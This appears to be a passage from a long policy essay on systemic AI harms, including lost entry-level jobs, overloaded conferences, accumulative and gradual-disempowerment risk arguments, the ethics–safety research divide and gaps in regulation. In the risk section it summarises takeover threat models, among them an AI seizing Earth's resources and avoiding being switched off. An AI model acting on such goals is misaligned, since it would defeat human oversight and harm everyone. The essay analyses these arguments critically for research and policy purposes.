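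In another setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 71% of cases and the coordinator in 84%. But Paliskara and colleagues raised the teams' success to 95% with a few instructions, such as never to send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit. The harm is preventable in that case, although different remedies worked in different settings. Rivals may also refuse to share a coordinator, and its mistakes would affect everybody.

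If a team of agents builds a medical device, the regulator that approves the device can still test the finished product. But when different people's agents clash, each may have followed its instructions, and no regulator is clearly responsible for the result. A clinic, for example, can set rules for its own booking system but isn't responsible for anything beyond it. A small research community has begun to study these failures, but the organisations that run shared systems are only partly responsible for them.

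### Institutions that can't keep up

AI can also overload institutions that have to read what people send them, because it makes submissions easy to produce but somebody still has to check each one. One extra paper or complaint is harmless and may be valuable, so its author has little reason not to submit it.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. At three reviews per paper, that means about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that authors can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding them. They therefore limited each author to five papers and required authors to give their names, publish their submissions and explain them on video. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600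 papers, or perhaps many more without such rules, and the total exceeded that range even with the rules in place.

Some of the additional papers may be excellent, so the increase alone doesn't measure the harm. The harm would come from hurried reviewers accepting wrong papers or rejecting good ones. Authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027. Under STOC's call for papers, reviewers may use language models if the authors consent. That saves time, but if most reviewers consult the same few models, a paper those models misjudge could be rejected by one conference after another.

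Limiting submissions also has drawbacks. The machine-learning conference ICLR is restricting submissions from groups of authors that include no reviewer. The previous year, it rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. Yet many were excellent, and a stricter limit could exclude others like them. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. These statements might help reviewers decide what to check, but they wouldn't reduce the number of papers.

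Software security has had a similar problem. The volunteers who maintain curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying people for reporting security flaws at the end of January 2026, after a flood of reports, many of them evidently written by AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports from 2025 described a real flaw.

Each institution is responsible for its own queue, and some can protect themselves. A conference can cap submissions, and a software project can stop paying for reports. A court has less freedom because people have a right to be heard, and an agency that consults the public usually has to consider the comments it receives. A cap in one place can also move the load elsewhere, since an author with eight papers can send five to STOC and three to another conference. No regulator or established research community is responsible for the total load across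 institutions.

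## Whether moderate harms can add up to a catastrophe

Fewer first jobs, fading skills and overloaded institutions each fall well short of a catastrophe, but some researchers argue that harms like these could combine into an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Whether moderate harms can add up to a catastrophe depends partly on the threshold. Many small losses can add up to $100 billion, which is already "catastrophic" on the severity scale by Saeri and colleagues. Small harms don't add up to an existential catastrophe so easily, because societies also repair damage.

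### When damage outruns repair

Suppose that each year AI does 0.75 units of damage to a society, and the society repairs 20% of any outstanding damage. The damage builds up to 3.75 units and stays there, because the society then repairs 0.75 units a year.

The result changes if damage also makes repair harder. Suppose the share of damage that the society can repair each year falls by one percentage point for each unit of damage. Damage now settles at 5 units, where the society repairs 15% of it a year. But if a war pushed damage above 15 units, the society would repair less than 5% a year, which is less than AI adds, so damage would keep growing even after the war ended. If AI did more than 1 unit of damage a year, damage would keep growing even without a war, because this society can never repair more than 1 unit a year.

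The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate how much has to be true for moderate harms to add up to a catastrophe. The society could suffer many harms that make one another worse and still recover. The harms lead to an irreversible loss only if they weaken its ability to recover enough to create a point of no return.

### A storm of smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, familiar from the work of Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, is that a superintelligent system will cause a sudden disaster. It usually rests on the premises that such a system could have almost any goal and that almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In one thought experiment, an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build computers.

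The accumulative hypothesis doesn't need a superintelligent system.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly, through almost every part of society | Along particular connections, such as from the economy to politics |
| Development | The system's power grows and nothing checks it | Disruptions amplify one another and weaken society's ability to correct itself |
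| Final step | The system's own actions | A triggering event that a stronger society might survive |

Kasirzadeh describes interactions between the economy, politics and the military. For example, surveillance could provoke resistance, and governments could respond with more surveillance. The threshold is the point at which society is too fragile to survive another shock. Kasirzadeh suggests using historical precedents and expert judgement to locate it, but leaves that to other work.

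The paper's main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, disinformation hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

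The scenario supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. An attack that left billions of people without electricity would be a disaster in a healthy society too, so this isn't a case of a modest shock bringing down a weakened society. The earlier harms mostly make recovery harder, and the scenario includes no explanation of what would still prevent recovery fifty years later.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why damage spreads quickly, but not why it lasts. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and international cooperation on vaccines helped.

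### People whom nobody needs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which society needn't collapse at all. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed as workers and officials.
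3. If AI does the work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Losses of influence spread. A company that grows rich through AI can lobby for laws that make it richer, for example.
6. If people lose influence over all these systems together, they may become unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

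People could end up comfortable but with very little say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer be sure of meeting their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues give no numerical threshold for either. This loss of influence could be irreversible because people would also lose the means of reversing it. Workers can't exert pressure by striking if nobody needs their labor, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

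*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI is not enough. If a country's ministries couldn't function without AI, its people would not be permanently disempowered as long as voters could still replace the government and the government could still replace the AI.

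The early stages might be hard to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want, even though people are still officially doing it.

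### Crises that weaken the response

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) comes closest to explaining why repair might fail. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately because they interact. Bales claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make things much worse, and that the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The model assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions.

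Bales suggests four ways in which harms from AI could weaken a society's response to other harms:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. As more people compete for a place in the elite, those who fail may try to overthrow it.
- Dealing with one harm uses up money and staff that others require, as COVID did in British hospitals.
- Rich people who can afford private hospitals and gated communities may not notice the harms, or may have little reason to act.
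- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

A small elite could take control of a society in this condition, and autonomous armies and AI surveillance might make those rulers impossible to remove. The society could also hand most decisions to competing AI systems, and any group that gave up AI would lose out to rivals that kept it. Or it could fail to stop an AI that seeks power. Bales doesn't specify how much damage would lead to one of these outcomes.

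Bales also openly focuses on interactions that make things worse and leaves out those that could help. For example, a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, and AI could make governments more capable. The omission is reasonable because Bales's aim is to find failures worth investigating, much as NASA does before a space mission. But without these interactions, the model can't be used to estimate how likely a polycrisis is, and the same method would find plausible disasters for electricity or the car.

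### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback loops that reinforce the harm, and treat people mostly as bystanders. Historically, people have often resisted. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. AI is also spreading at different speeds and under different laws in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

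The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Resistance can also fail, as the textile workers' did, or turn into a destructive conflict. Jedlička accepts this, and warns that past recoveries don't guarantee another one. So the objection suggests that a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but not that a good outcome is much more likely.

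Institutions have begun to adapt on a small scale. The computer science conference STOC limited submissions per author, and the European endoscopy society advises hospitals to train doctors without relying exclusively on AI. Neither measure has clearly worked yet, but the three arguments mostly leave out corrections of this kind.

The interactions between harms are largely assumed. Bales cites evidence for many of the separate harms, and historical theories about inequality and unrest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart from capable AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to live, but this pathway is a hypothesis. The crucial question is whether harms from AI make a society slower to recover, and none of these works measures that.

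If the accumulative hypothesis is right, societies should take longer to recover from each successive shock, so steady recovery times after cyberattacks or market crashes would be evidence against it. Bales's model would look weaker if serious harms usually led to reforms that reduced other harms as well.

The argument by Kulveit and colleagues would be seriously weakened if AI came to do most of a country's work and ordinary people kept their incomes and political influence. Oil states are a rough comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil and depend less on what their citizens earn. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even if a government no longer needs most people's labour. None of this evidence would be conclusive, because until someone specifies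 a threshold, a defender of the argument can say that it lies further ahead.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that AI could replace human labour but doubts that all people would lose power. All income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. People with money would still decide which films and ideas succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was happening and agree to stop it.

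The post therefore predicts that power will concentrate in a small elite unless AI is misaligned. Its guess is that well-aligned AI leaving everybody powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but that would no longer help if nobody paid for human labour. They also point out that people can keep formal power while losing real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example also gives some support to the other side, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and they would almost certainly have noticed the loss.

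I find the criticism persuasive about who would lose power, but it isn't very reassuring, because permanent control by a small elite could be an existential catastrophe by Bales's definition. Such control is also the worst form of power centralisation, and no regulator is currently dedicated to the political side of power centralisation.

### Reasons to act without a catastrophe

Moderate harms may deserve attention even if they lead to nothing worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. If so, they think job losses, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the press matter far more than the catastrophes that many safety researchers fear. They generally recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, which would also help a society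 cope with smaller harms.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and objects to giving risks a low priority because they are speculative or not yet immediate. Its argument is a good reason to keep working on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't weaken the case for acting on moderate harms, because a graduate who never gets a first job is worse off whether or not a catastrophe occurs.

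A rough calculation shows when a moderate harm's link to catastrophe would matter. Suppose doctors' loss of diagnostic skill kills 100 patients a year. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 80 million chance each year of killing everybody also amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. If the loss of skill adds less risk than that, the patients' deaths are the stronger reason to act. The risk of catastrophe becomes the stronger reason if the loss of skill adds more, or if we also count future generations who would never live. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence, so it would be unwise to base the case for protecting those patients on it.

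### Catastrophic risk or social policy

If the accumulative view is right, moderate harms belong in catastrophic-risk work. Kasirzadeh warns that separate frameworks for social and existential risks can let risks build up unnoticed. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

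Catastrophic-risk researchers have started to take up the subject. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the argument by Kulveit and colleagues as a position paper in 2025. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents such disempowerment as an existential risk that could arise even if AI systems never seek power.

But these researchers have no authority over graduate hiring or media ownership, and testing models more carefully wouldn't give them any. Even *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which treats gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk, concludes that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. Labour ministries and welfare agencies already do this kind of work.

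If the harms matter for their own sake, they belong with social policy from the start. A labour ministry can improve apprenticeships without a theory of how job losses might contribute to a catastrophe. But each agency would then monitor only its own harm, and none would check whether job losses, disinformation and concentrated power were making one another worse.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work until the problem is clearer, when better AI could help to solve it. That could avoid a lot of wasted effort, but somebody would still have to watch for warning signs and be able to act on them. Some harms, such as the loss of a profession's skills, may be hard to reverse by then.

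## Why these harms lack an owner

Researchers study the fall in entry-level hiring, the growing similarity of people's writing, and the rejection of some applicants by every employer's software, but no regulator is responsible for addressing these harms. Other harms lack both regulators and researchers, such as skills losing their value, companies gaining political power through AI, and institutions being sent more than they can read. The rift between AI ethics and AI safety is real, but it explains few of the research gaps that people often blame on it, and the gaps in regulation have other causes.

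### Two communities that rarely write together

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. If these researchers had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half.

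The published figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one community seems to exclude mixed authors, whose work matches both the ethics and the safety keywords. They make up 51% of the network's 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within their own community. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, those figures imply about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the two groups. The share within one community is then 177 / 213, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure without counting any collaboration that involves a mixed author. So specialists rarely collaborate across the divide, but about half of the authors with at least two papers are not specialists.

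Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors carry 88.1% of these links. (The paper's summary gives the figure as over 85% and attributes it to 5% of papers.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the ethics and safety labels at random, the top 5% still carried 86.4%, so a few prolific people would carry most of the links even if there were no divide. A better sign of separation, though a modest one, is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

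Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate each of their 3,555 papers on how far it engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Of the papers with full text available, 95.4% scored low on both. Among the other 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much engagement, 59 connected them, and 32 (fewer than 1% of all the papers) openly attacked the other field.

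The ratings are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. It is also unclear what percentage would be normal. A paper on faulty face matches has little need to discuss reward hacking, and nobody has made the same measurement for another pair of neighbouring fields.

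### Whether the separation causes gaps

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers are mostly alone in studying software that manages workers, automated decisions that people can't appeal, and data that companies collect without consent. They also write much more about labour conditions and the environment than safety researchers do. Safety researchers are mostly alone in studying outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, and collusion among AI agents. Both fields study opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

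One competent research community is enough to study a harm, so it doesn't matter much that safety researchers seldom write about labour. Ethics researchers do, and so do labour economists, who belong to neither field. The separation between safety and ethics should do the most damage when each field covers only half of a problem.

Harms from many AI systems acting together fall between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers study how agents collude, while ethics researchers study what happens when many organisations build on the same components. Among the 163 papers that engage with or draw on the other field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six on whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together. Few harm taxonomies or US federal documents mention these risks either. The rift between the fields is most plausibly to blame here, but the subject is also new, which alone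 could explain much of the neglect.

The rift between ethics and safety research explains the other research gaps less well, because a joint conference would not supply the missing measures or data. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the worth of a skill, the political power a company gains from its AI, or a person's autonomy. To study overload across institutions, they would need records from many conferences, courts and software projects that have little reason to share them.

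Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", the complaint that ethics researchers recommend things like justice or inclusion without giving engineers anything specific to build. The same complaint applies to research on lost worth and political power, so a researcher who wants a clear result has good reason to choose a subject with a benchmark.

### The claim that catastrophe distracts

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of extinction draws money, talent and political attention away from people whom AI already harms. The editors of *Nature* made this argument in 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, traces the problem to setting priorities by multiplying the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them. By this method, a one-in-a-billion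 chance of saving a trillion future lives is worth 1,000 lives, and a large enough imagined future outweighs almost any present harm.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that this method neglects harms with long causal chains. For example, human rights violations could weaken a democracy and leave it unable to cooperate against a later threat. That chain is harder to model than an AI system that escapes control. They acknowledge that showing such a bias would take further research. If it exists, it would affect many of the harms discussed here.

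Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential-risk items made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them worry less about immediate harms.

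The second experiment did produce one result that pointed the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

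These results concern members of the public who have just read five headlines. A minister with one bill to introduce, or a foundation with a fixed budget, is under much more pressure to choose between harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

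The evidence on institutions is limited, but it doesn't favour the claim that concern about extinction distracts from AI's current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, months after public interest in extinction surged, and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The next month, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work that focuses largely on AI's current effects. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research, but nobody knows how much of that money would otherwise have gone to labour or privacy. Among the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined, more than twice as many mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals.

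Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, challenge the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by creating hype and investment. They suggest that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. They accept, however, that technology executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

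Distraction is therefore a weak explanation for why these harms lack an owner. It is weakest for the loss of first jobs, because participants in the experiments already ranked job losses among AI's most pressing risks. No regulator is responsible for this harm still, so public concern is evidently not enough to make one responsible.

### When several regulators could act

In 2003, the legal scholar William Buzbee described how a problem can go unregulated because too many bodies could deal with it. This happens in a regulatory commons, where several regulators could claim the problem but none has a jurisdiction that matches its causes and effects. Nobody owns the opportunity to regulate, just as none of the herders in the traditional tragedy of the commons owns the pasture they overgraze.

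People who want action then don't know whom to ask. One responsible agency would probably notice 2,000 complaints, but if they are spread over eight agencies, each receives about 250 and may conclude that few people care. An agency that acts anyway has to pay for the work and can't control the other seven, whose decisions may make its rule useless. If it does nothing, few people will blame it, because the other seven did nothing either.

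The doctors who lose their skill at finding tumours are a good example. In the United States, at least five kinds of body have some influence over the problem:

| Body | What it usually examines | Why it could miss the lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Whether the software is safe and effective | The software is accurate |
| State medical board | Whether one doctor is fit to practise | The doctor is no worse than colleagues |
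| Hospital | The quality of its own care | Results look good while the software is running |
| Training programme | Whether a new doctor meets the standard | The skill fades after training |
| Malpractice court | Whether a careless doctor injured a patient | The doctor was as careful as others would have been |

The FDA could ask how doctors perform after the software is switched off, and a medical board could require practice without it. But each can reasonably see the problem as someone else's responsibility.

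A regulatory commons could also explain why nobody is clearly responsible for dependence on a few AI suppliers, which concerns competition, procurement and national security officials. But it can't explain why nobody protects entry-level jobs or the value of a skill. Hardly any agency can make private firms hire beginners, so agencies have no shared opportunity to neglect.

The evidence for Buzbee's theory comes mostly from outside AI. Wiseman, for example, applied it to land suitable for renewable energy and argued for regional governance. I know of no study of whether agencies hold back on AI for the reasons Buzbee gives. To find out, researchers would have to examine how agencies handled complaints and whether they declined to act because they expected another agency to do so.

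Buzbee predicts that regulation of such problems will come in bursts, sometimes strict ones, after a crisis has caught the public's attention. The history of finance fits this prediction. Before 2008, financial supervisors concentrated on whether each bank was sound. After the crash, the United States and several other governments created bodies to watch for dangers to the whole system. A profession that loses its skill over fifteen years may never produce a crisis that would prompt such regulation.

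### When too many people cause the harm

A regulatory commons concerns the bodies that could reduce a harm, but a related difficulty arises with the people who cause it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, it may be impossible to hold any of them responsible.

If 5,000 firms each hire six fewer graduates because of AI, 30,000 people miss out on a first job. Each firm accounts for 0.02% of the loss and may have broken no rule. None of the 30,000 can prove which firm would have hired them, so they have nobody to sue. The firms could fairly blame the AI developer, but the developer could reply that it never told anyone to stop hiring.

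Many people and organizations also contribute to the flood of unreliable web pages, the growing similarity of people's writing, and the overloading of institutions. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which shared responsibility leaves nobody responsible, but their warning is drawn from a survey and is not a measurement. The best evidence that these harms lack an owner is that liability law usually requires a claimant to connect an injury to a particular defendant.

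However, the problem of many hands need not prevent regulation. Millions of drivers pollute the air, and governments limit the exhaust from each car without working out whose fumes made a particular child ill. This works because exhaust is measurable and each car adds to the total. The computer science conference STOC could limit papers per author for the same reason. But an inspector can't measure the vacancies that a firm never advertised, and a single AI-assisted essay isn't harmful. So the problem of many hands leaves a harm without a regulator mainly when individual contributors do nothing that a regulator could limit.

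### Mandates that stop at a boundary

Agencies mostly deal with AI through powers they already had. According to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, the US Federal Trade Commission has explained how its authority over unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI systems, and the FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. This lets experienced staff act without waiting for a new law, but only on harms that fall within powers created for other purposes.

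Some regulatory boundaries separate sectors. If hospitals, banks and schools all rent the same model and it fails, each regulator sees only the failure in its own sector. Other boundaries limit review to one case at a time. A medical board reviews one doctor, and the usual American test for hiring discrimination covers one employer and one job.

Narrow mandates explain particularly well why shared errors in hiring lack an owner. The comparison with finance supports this, since financial supervisors have a mandate to protect a whole system and have taken up the danger of herding by AI traders despite little evidence of it. The comparison isn't perfect, because financial regulators also have more money than most regulators and clear memories of the 2008 crisis.

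A new AI agency would not automatically remove these boundaries. AI Now points out that somebody would have to define the new agency's jurisdiction, and that existing agencies might have to hand over some of their work or agree to collaborate.

### How Britain narrowed a mandate

A body with a broad mandate can also lose part of it. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

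People disagreed about how much had changed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Kyle insisted that the work wouldn't change, and Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, said its focus had been on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, although Sunak's speech may have promised more than the institute went on to do.

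The AI Security Institute's current work is broader than its new name suggests. Its research agenda includes "societal resilience", which covers risks that emerge as advanced AI spreads and interacts with economic and social structures, and "human influence", which covers AI that manipulates people or influences them without their noticing. In April 2026, the institute published work on making models less likely to flatter users, and in May it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Under the new name, it also announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on (*Strengthening AI Resilience*).

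The government narrowed the institute's mandate mainly by removing bias, which has other owners. In his letter, Kyle assigns it to other programmes in the same department, and Britain has an equality regulator. The systemic harms stayed on the agenda, but the institute is a research body, so it can study them but not regulate them.

The case also suggests that some harms lack an owner because governments don't want to assign one. Freedom of speech is politically contentious, and a government institute that judged which AI-written articles distort public debate would soon face opposition. This probably helps explain why so few countries have a regulator for unreliable information or political polarisation. Unlike the other causes, this reluctance may be a defensible choice.

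### Reports that record events

Regulators learn about many dangers from incident reports. A report normally describes one event that happened on a specific date, the person it affected, and the system that caused it. California's reporting deadlines, for instance, run from the day a developer discovers an incident.

Gradual harms rarely produce such an event. If the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had maintained their earlier detection rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients they later examined without AI, but nobody could identify those 39 patients. A doctor who finds nothing is usually right, so no single examination would have led to a report. Researchers could see the decline only by comparing the earlier and later detection rates.

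A rise in incident reports doesn't show whether AI systems have become more harmful. If a database has 50 reports of dangerous medical advice from chatbots one year and 100 the next, the chatbots may have become worse, more people may have used them, or journalists may have become more interested. To tell these explanations apart, somebody has to know how often people asked for medical advice and received good answers. AI companies have much of that information but publish little of it.

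This cause explains why lost skill, converging ideas and surrendered decisions attract little official attention. It doesn't explain the loss of entry-level jobs, because payroll records and household surveys track employment even when nothing dramatic happens. Economists noticed the fall in entry-level hiring within a few years and now study it, but no regulator is responsible for it. Better monitoring therefore helps only if somebody has the power to respond.

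Incident reporting also affects the other causes. A regulatory commons tends to last until a crisis, and a harm that produces no incidents is unlikely to cause one until late. The researchers who might improve incident reporting are also unevenly split between safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers that connect the two fields discuss what information and authority public overseers need, a theme that includes audits and incident reporting. Only one of the 21 corresponding ethics papers does. If safety researchers design most of the reporting systems, those systems may favour sudden model failures over slow workplace changes. These numbers are small, though, and several ethics papers that criticise the safety field also discuss public oversight.

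### What companies have to lose

AI companies know more than anyone else about how people use their products, and that knowledge could help them reduce these harms. But Loi and colleagues argue that companies prefer to discuss extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. The business continues unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter.

AI companies' commercial interests don't consistently favour work on catastrophic risks over immediate harms. One way to avoid a catastrophe is to stop building more powerful models, which would threaten an AI company's business more than most labour or privacy laws would. Companies also work on some immediate harms. Swoboda and colleagues observe that recent corporate communications show strong concern about harms that affect a company's brand. For example, a chatbot that insults a customer embarrasses the company, which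 can usually fix the problem without giving up sales.

Incentives to prevent a harm are weakest when the harm comes from the product's success. A company that sells software to replace junior staff would have to sell less of it to protect entry-level jobs, and a company whose customers can't easily leave would have to make leaving easier. If either company did this alone, a competitor could take its business, and the harm would continue. Similarly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers on the race between AI developers largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagree mainly about whether anyone can enforce cooperation.

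Weak incentives therefore explain why companies have done little about dependence on suppliers, the devaluation of skills and the loss of first jobs. The leading companies' risk frameworks omit these harms, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the companies wrote those frameworks to address catastrophes. Stronger evidence would be a case where a company knew of a cheap way to reduce dependence and rejected it to protect sales.

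The explanation works less well for overloaded institutions. An AI company earns very little from the extra papers authors send to one conference, and would lose little by discouraging them. Its main difficulty would be telling careless submissions from good ones.

### Whether overlapping rules are the larger problem

Some critics think having too many regulators is a bigger problem for AI than having too few. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet argue in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that policymakers treat AI by analogy with products, platforms or infrastructure, which creates overlapping and often contradictory regimes. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that fragmented rules raise compliance costs, which small firms find hardest to bear. It also holds that existing technology-neutral laws already cover most harms from AI.

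Rules meant to restrain the largest AI companies could end up concentrating power by protecting those companies from smaller competitors. If complying with five sets of rules costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million, but 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion.

The claim about existing law holds for many harms but not for several discussed here. General law deals with fraud, leaks of personal data and agreements to fix prices. It doesn't stop pricing programs from keeping prices high without an agreement, and it gives no remedy to an applicant whom ten employers rejected because of the same lawful error. The think tank also warns that technology-specific rules can be both too broad and too narrow, forbidding useful products while missing actual harms. That is a reason to write such rules carefully, but it also shows how overlap and gaps can exist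 together.

How governments divide shared authority partly determines whether it leads to too much regulation or too little. *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, by Parisi, Schulz and Klick, models different ways of allocating decisions among several bodies. If each of five agencies can issue rules alone, a company may have to obey five sets, but if all five have to agree, any one can block a rule the other four want.

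In Buzbee's theory, even agencies with the power to act alone may do nothing if they expect little credit. This would explain why several agencies address some harms while others are neglected. Privacy and discrimination have recognisable victims and established laws, so an agency or a legislator can take credit for protecting someone, which isn't possible when a profession gradually loses its skill. The federal documents fit this explanation, since far more of them mention privacy than power centralisation, but they don't prove that credit is the reason.

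Some critics say AI rules overlap and others say they leave gaps, and both could be right about the same hospital. A hospital that buys software to find tumours may have to comply with separate rules on privacy, medical devices and discrimination, yet have no duty to check whether its doctors can still read a scan without the software.

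## How these harms could be assigned

An AI harm can gain a regulator fairly quickly. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no regulator had taken responsibility for emotional dependence on chatbots, where people rely on one for comfort or company so much that it hurts them. By December 2026, three American states and China had rules in force against it, and nine more states had passed laws that take effect in 2027. This history suggests which of the remaining harms could gain a regulator in the same way and which need a different arrangement.

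### How chatbot dependence gained regulators

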